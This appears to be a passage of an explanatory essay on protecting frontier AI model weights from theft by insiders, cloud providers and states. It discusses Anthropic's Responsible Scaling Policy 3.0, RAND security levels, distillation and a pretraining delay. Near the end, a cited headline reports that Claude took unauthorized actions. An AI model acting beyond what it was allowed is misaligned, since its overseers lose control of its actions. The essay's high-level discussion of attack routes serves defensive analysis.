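The dispute mixes two questions, what Anthropic promised and how secure the weights are. Habryka has the better reading of the promise. Anthropic attached its footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners' data centers in a separate clause on third-party environments. A commenter who searched RAND's report on weights found that its discussions of insiders almost always refer to employees. Anthropic does have a procedural defense, because version 2.2 lets it resolve unintentional ambiguity by following the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Anthropic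 can therefore settle the meaning itself, but outsiders can't know in advance what it will decide.

Even on Habryka's reading, Anthropic is in breach only if it lacks strong protection against a provider's team, which is a technical question. Another commenter defended the providers, citing Amazon's Nitro system as typical of any competent provider. The commenter pointed to NCC Group's review, which found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim to have shut out its own operators. On this view, someone with physical access to a server still can't read what is on it. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of getting past such protections. He believed a mildly sophisticated team could extract unencrypted weights from a typical rack of machines running Claude.

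Nitro is a good defense against a rogue technician, who has only the tools and permissions Amazon gives him. It is less convincing against a theft ordered by Amazon's leadership, because the company designs the system and could assign the engineers who know it best. The physical attacks and hardware flaws that Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed support Habryka, but he based his estimate on reading and conversations with people in the field and offered no demonstration. Changing the definition of an insider would not make the weights safer from engineers acting on Amazon's orders. Outsiders would need to know which protections Anthropic uses at each provider to judge the risk, and Clinton had said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

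## Whether a commercial lab can withstand a state

Anthropic's 2025 security standard did not cover attacks by any state that specifically targeted the company. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, does address such attacks, but mostly in recommendations for the whole industry.

### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful lab paused to build better defenses and its rivals did not, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought that the strongest safeguards in its earlier plans might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It gave the example of RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

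The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It includes SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry, at two thresholds.

| What the AI could do | Recommended for all frontier developers | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | A strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes such attacks significantly more likely, which probably means security roughly at SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats early |
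| Replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields such as AI or weapons development | The same argument for every user, including those backed by leading states, which again probably means roughly SL4 | "Moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, along with central logs of development work and published risk reports |

On its own, Anthropic promises to research defenses against states but doesn't promise to have them. It would delay its own development to meet something like the industry standard in two situations. In the first, it has a model at the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. That evidence would be hard to get because labs keep the details of their security secret.

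Anthropic's citation of RAND is weaker support than it appears. RAND called SL5 impossible, not SL4, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to reach SL5. RAND did warn that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. SL4 may also be too low for the research threshold. It is meant to stop a leading state's standard operations, and an AI that could replace a top research team would be an obvious candidate for that state's few top priorities.

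### Was the retreat foreseeable?

Habryka replied, in a forum discussion of version 3.0, that he had predicted this. The original policy had committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements, and people generally understood the later levels to require protection against state-backed hackers. Habryka recalled telling people repeatedly that this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. By his account, employees dismissed the warning and said the company was ready to pause. Many told him to defer to Clinton, who they said thought Anthropic was on track. This is third-hand evidence of Clinton's view, which he is not known to have stated publicly.

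Habryka thinks these assurances did harm. When people told him that the United States had to beat China in AI, he would answer that China would steal the weights of any really powerful model. They would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. He believes some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how drastic the necessary measures were.

Karnofsky defended the change, saying he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also acknowledged that he now better understood how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers. Another participant said they had often discussed SL5 with funders and policy groups but had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy. Habryka replied that he meant people outside computer security.

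Anthropic comes close to agreeing with Habryka that the difficulty was foreseeable. It says it recognized from the start that some later safeguards, such as those against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. That statement is about misuse rather than theft, but it is hard to reconcile with the confidence Habryka remembers. It is harder to establish how many people the assurances misled, because the evidence is mostly private conversations.

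### The case for a closed system

One participant asked Habryka how security against state attackers could be unachievable when the US government already used Claude with classified information. Habryka replied that the copy on top-secret networks is probably reasonably secure, but that Anthropic also keeps the weights in many data centers that have to be connected to the internet, and could stop only by shutting down its consumer product and losing 99 percent of its income. The participant then argued more narrowly that a lab could do its most advanced AI research on protected servers even if it couldn't secure the models it sells. The objection to this was that building the infrastructure would halt frontier training for months, if not years.

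The narrower claim fits RAND's account of SL5, in which the weights stay on an isolated network except for the copy in production. A model that a lab uses only for research has no production copy. The objection is about cost and time, but nobody in the exchange offered a calculation of either. A lab could also build the closed site while it kept training elsewhere, although its newest models would stay at the less secure site until the closed one opened. A lab that makes its money from its models will also want to sell the best ones eventually.

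In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes a broader case for optimism. He focuses on protecting the weights rather than everything, because the weights are enormous and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. He compares them to the private keys behind secure web browsing. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people use the system. For AI, he imagines data centers where several people must approve any transfer of weights, and where the equipment at both ends of each cable passes only approved kinds of requests and answers.

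A private key, though, is small enough for one small tamper-resistant device to hold it and do all the work that requires it, while a large model has to run on many chips at once. Brundage's comparison depends on comparable devices for AI, which did not yet exist when RAND recommended in 2024 that engineers develop them. He wrote that confidential computing in early 2025 did not scale to full-size models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers.

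Brundage aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. Because training costs keep rising, the cost of theft has to rise too. A thief with a $200 million plan would do better to train his own model if training costs $100 million, but stealing is far cheaper if training costs $2 billion.

### Why the gap exists

A thief needs only one of the many copies of a model's weights, and RAND stresses that strong security in one place doesn't make up for weak security in another. The software around the weights also has many flaws. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of the world's internet traffic, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years, and RAND expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any time.

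AI labs make themselves harder to defend by constantly changing their systems. They depend on chips, code and data from many suppliers, and their researchers want to talk freely and try things quickly. Some weak points are outside the office. The break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

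Governments vet people who handle their secrets, but Brundage thinks American labs can't require security clearances for everyone because too many essential staff are not citizens. Companies also know less than governments about how foreign intelligence services operate. RAND says a security team at SL4 needs specific experience with state attackers. One participant in the forum discussion had heard AI security specialists criticize Clinton, saying he had never worked in cybersecurity for an intelligence agency. This secondhand criticism would apply to most people who have spent their careers in business.

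Stronger security also has drawbacks, mainly that it slows a company down. Brundage thinks a measure that halved a company's pace would be untenable when its closest competitor is a few months behind. The company may not even suffer if its security fails. If a state steals the weights and the public never finds out, the theft harms national security but not the company's sales or reputation.

State attackers have succeeded even against governments, which have many advantages that labs lack. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds some of the government's most sensitive personal information. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, a program with more than $50 billion of intellectual property, and built a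 similar aircraft. Brundage adds Israel and the United States' sabotage of Natanz, a closely guarded Iranian uranium plant. Natanz is the least similar case, since getting malicious code into a building is easier than getting terabytes out. All three examples come from the public record of failures, which leaves out attacks that defenders stopped without publicity.

### Where the labs stand

Public estimates of the labs' security are few and rough. In 2024, RAND's experts believed that many organizations had already adopted many of its measures, especially at the lower levels. Ladish gave his verdict in his title that same year, though he was encouraged that many more people had started working on the problem. In early 2025, Brundage wrote that the leading companies were not ready for sophisticated state attackers, and that some were gradually working toward readiness while others didn't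 even aspire to it.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently judged its own security and alignment not yet good enough for training its next generation of models. He did not give a RAND level. None of these estimates rests on an inspection that an outsider could check, and a lab has good reason not to publish a list of its weaknesses.

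### What protecting the weights leaves open

A state that can't get the weights may try to steal the lab's techniques instead. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a developer two years behind in technique needs eight times as much computing power for the same result, and stolen techniques could close the gap at once. They also stay useful longer than a stolen model, because the state can use them in every model it trains afterward.

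The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The main defense is compartmentalization, in which each person knows only part of the whole. At the upper levels, this involves isolated workplaces, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. These measures would probably slow research more than locking up the weights does. Brundage thinks protecting most of these secrets is too expensive. He prioritizes protecting the weights because techniques are useful only to someone with the hardware to apply them.

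Distillation needs only the model's answers, so the copier doesn't have to break in. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had conducted some 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not look unusual. Brundage sees no easy way to stop distillation without making the product less useful, but he doubts that it copies everything. He points out that even if DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled one of OpenAI's models to make R1, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best model on various tests.

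Better defenses against distillation could make theft more attractive. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), thought American labs had made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies. RogerDearnaley also saw a growing case for keeping China from stealing the weights instead, because AI had become so capable at hacking, mathematics and cryptography.

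Semafor reported in June 2026 on suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Access to a model is different from theft of its weights. An intruder using another person's account can do real damage, for instance by searching for software flaws, but the lab can close the account, leaving him with only the answers he has saved.

### Could weak security slow a race?

Habryka has also questioned whether better protection of weights is desirable. He imagines two competing countries, neither of which knows how far ahead the other is, so each fears the worst and speeds up. If each could steal the other's models, both would know who was ahead, and a country would have less reason to race for a lead that its rival could copy. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the second half of this argument but does not claim that the effect is likely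 or that weight security does more harm than good. Habryka wasn't confident of his conclusion either.

Other participants in that discussion pointed out that a thief learns how good the model is and also gets to use it. One of them imagined a lab whose AI automates most AI research. At full speed, the lab could reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within eight months. A rival with a fifth of the computing power steals the weights. Since the lab can't be sure how fast the rival will move, it has to allow for losing in as little as five months, so it can't risk slowing down. Without the theft, the rival would need at least another 12 months to build a comparable system. The lab would then have 17 months for work that takes eight, and could use the extra nine for safety or negotiation.

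Habryka replied that computing power may matter more than the weights, in which case stealing them would change less. He also rejected the idea that rivals could reassure each other by offering limited access, because nobody could be sure of being shown the strongest model. But his argument works only if weak security lets in only major powers, and those powers relax when they see what the lab has. A lab that can't keep out one state will have trouble keeping out others, including some that aren't in the race.

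### What Anthropic is trying

In 2026, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and gave security work to some of the researchers who train its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

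In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and the company would wait longer if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It makes sense to do this work before training starts, because a partly trained model already has weights worth stealing.

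Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training anyway. Another thought somebody inside would expose a fake pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect.

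Lifland's estimate measures how much the delay slows AI down, not how much safer it makes the weights. Six weeks is enough to finish controls that are already under way, such as a tighter egress limit. It is far too short to reach the top of RAND's scale, where some measures may take years and involve redesigning data centers. But the delay does show that Anthropic can pause for a while even if its competitors don't, which weakens the argument that a lab acting alone can do little.

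Governments could help with some of what a company can't do alone. Brundage wants public money for research on confidential computing, incentives for chip companies to bring it to market sooner, and well-documented designs that every lab can use, so that no single company pays the whole cost. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to assess their security risks each time they start training a new frontier model. The law would also give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could verify that a company's controls work as described. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.
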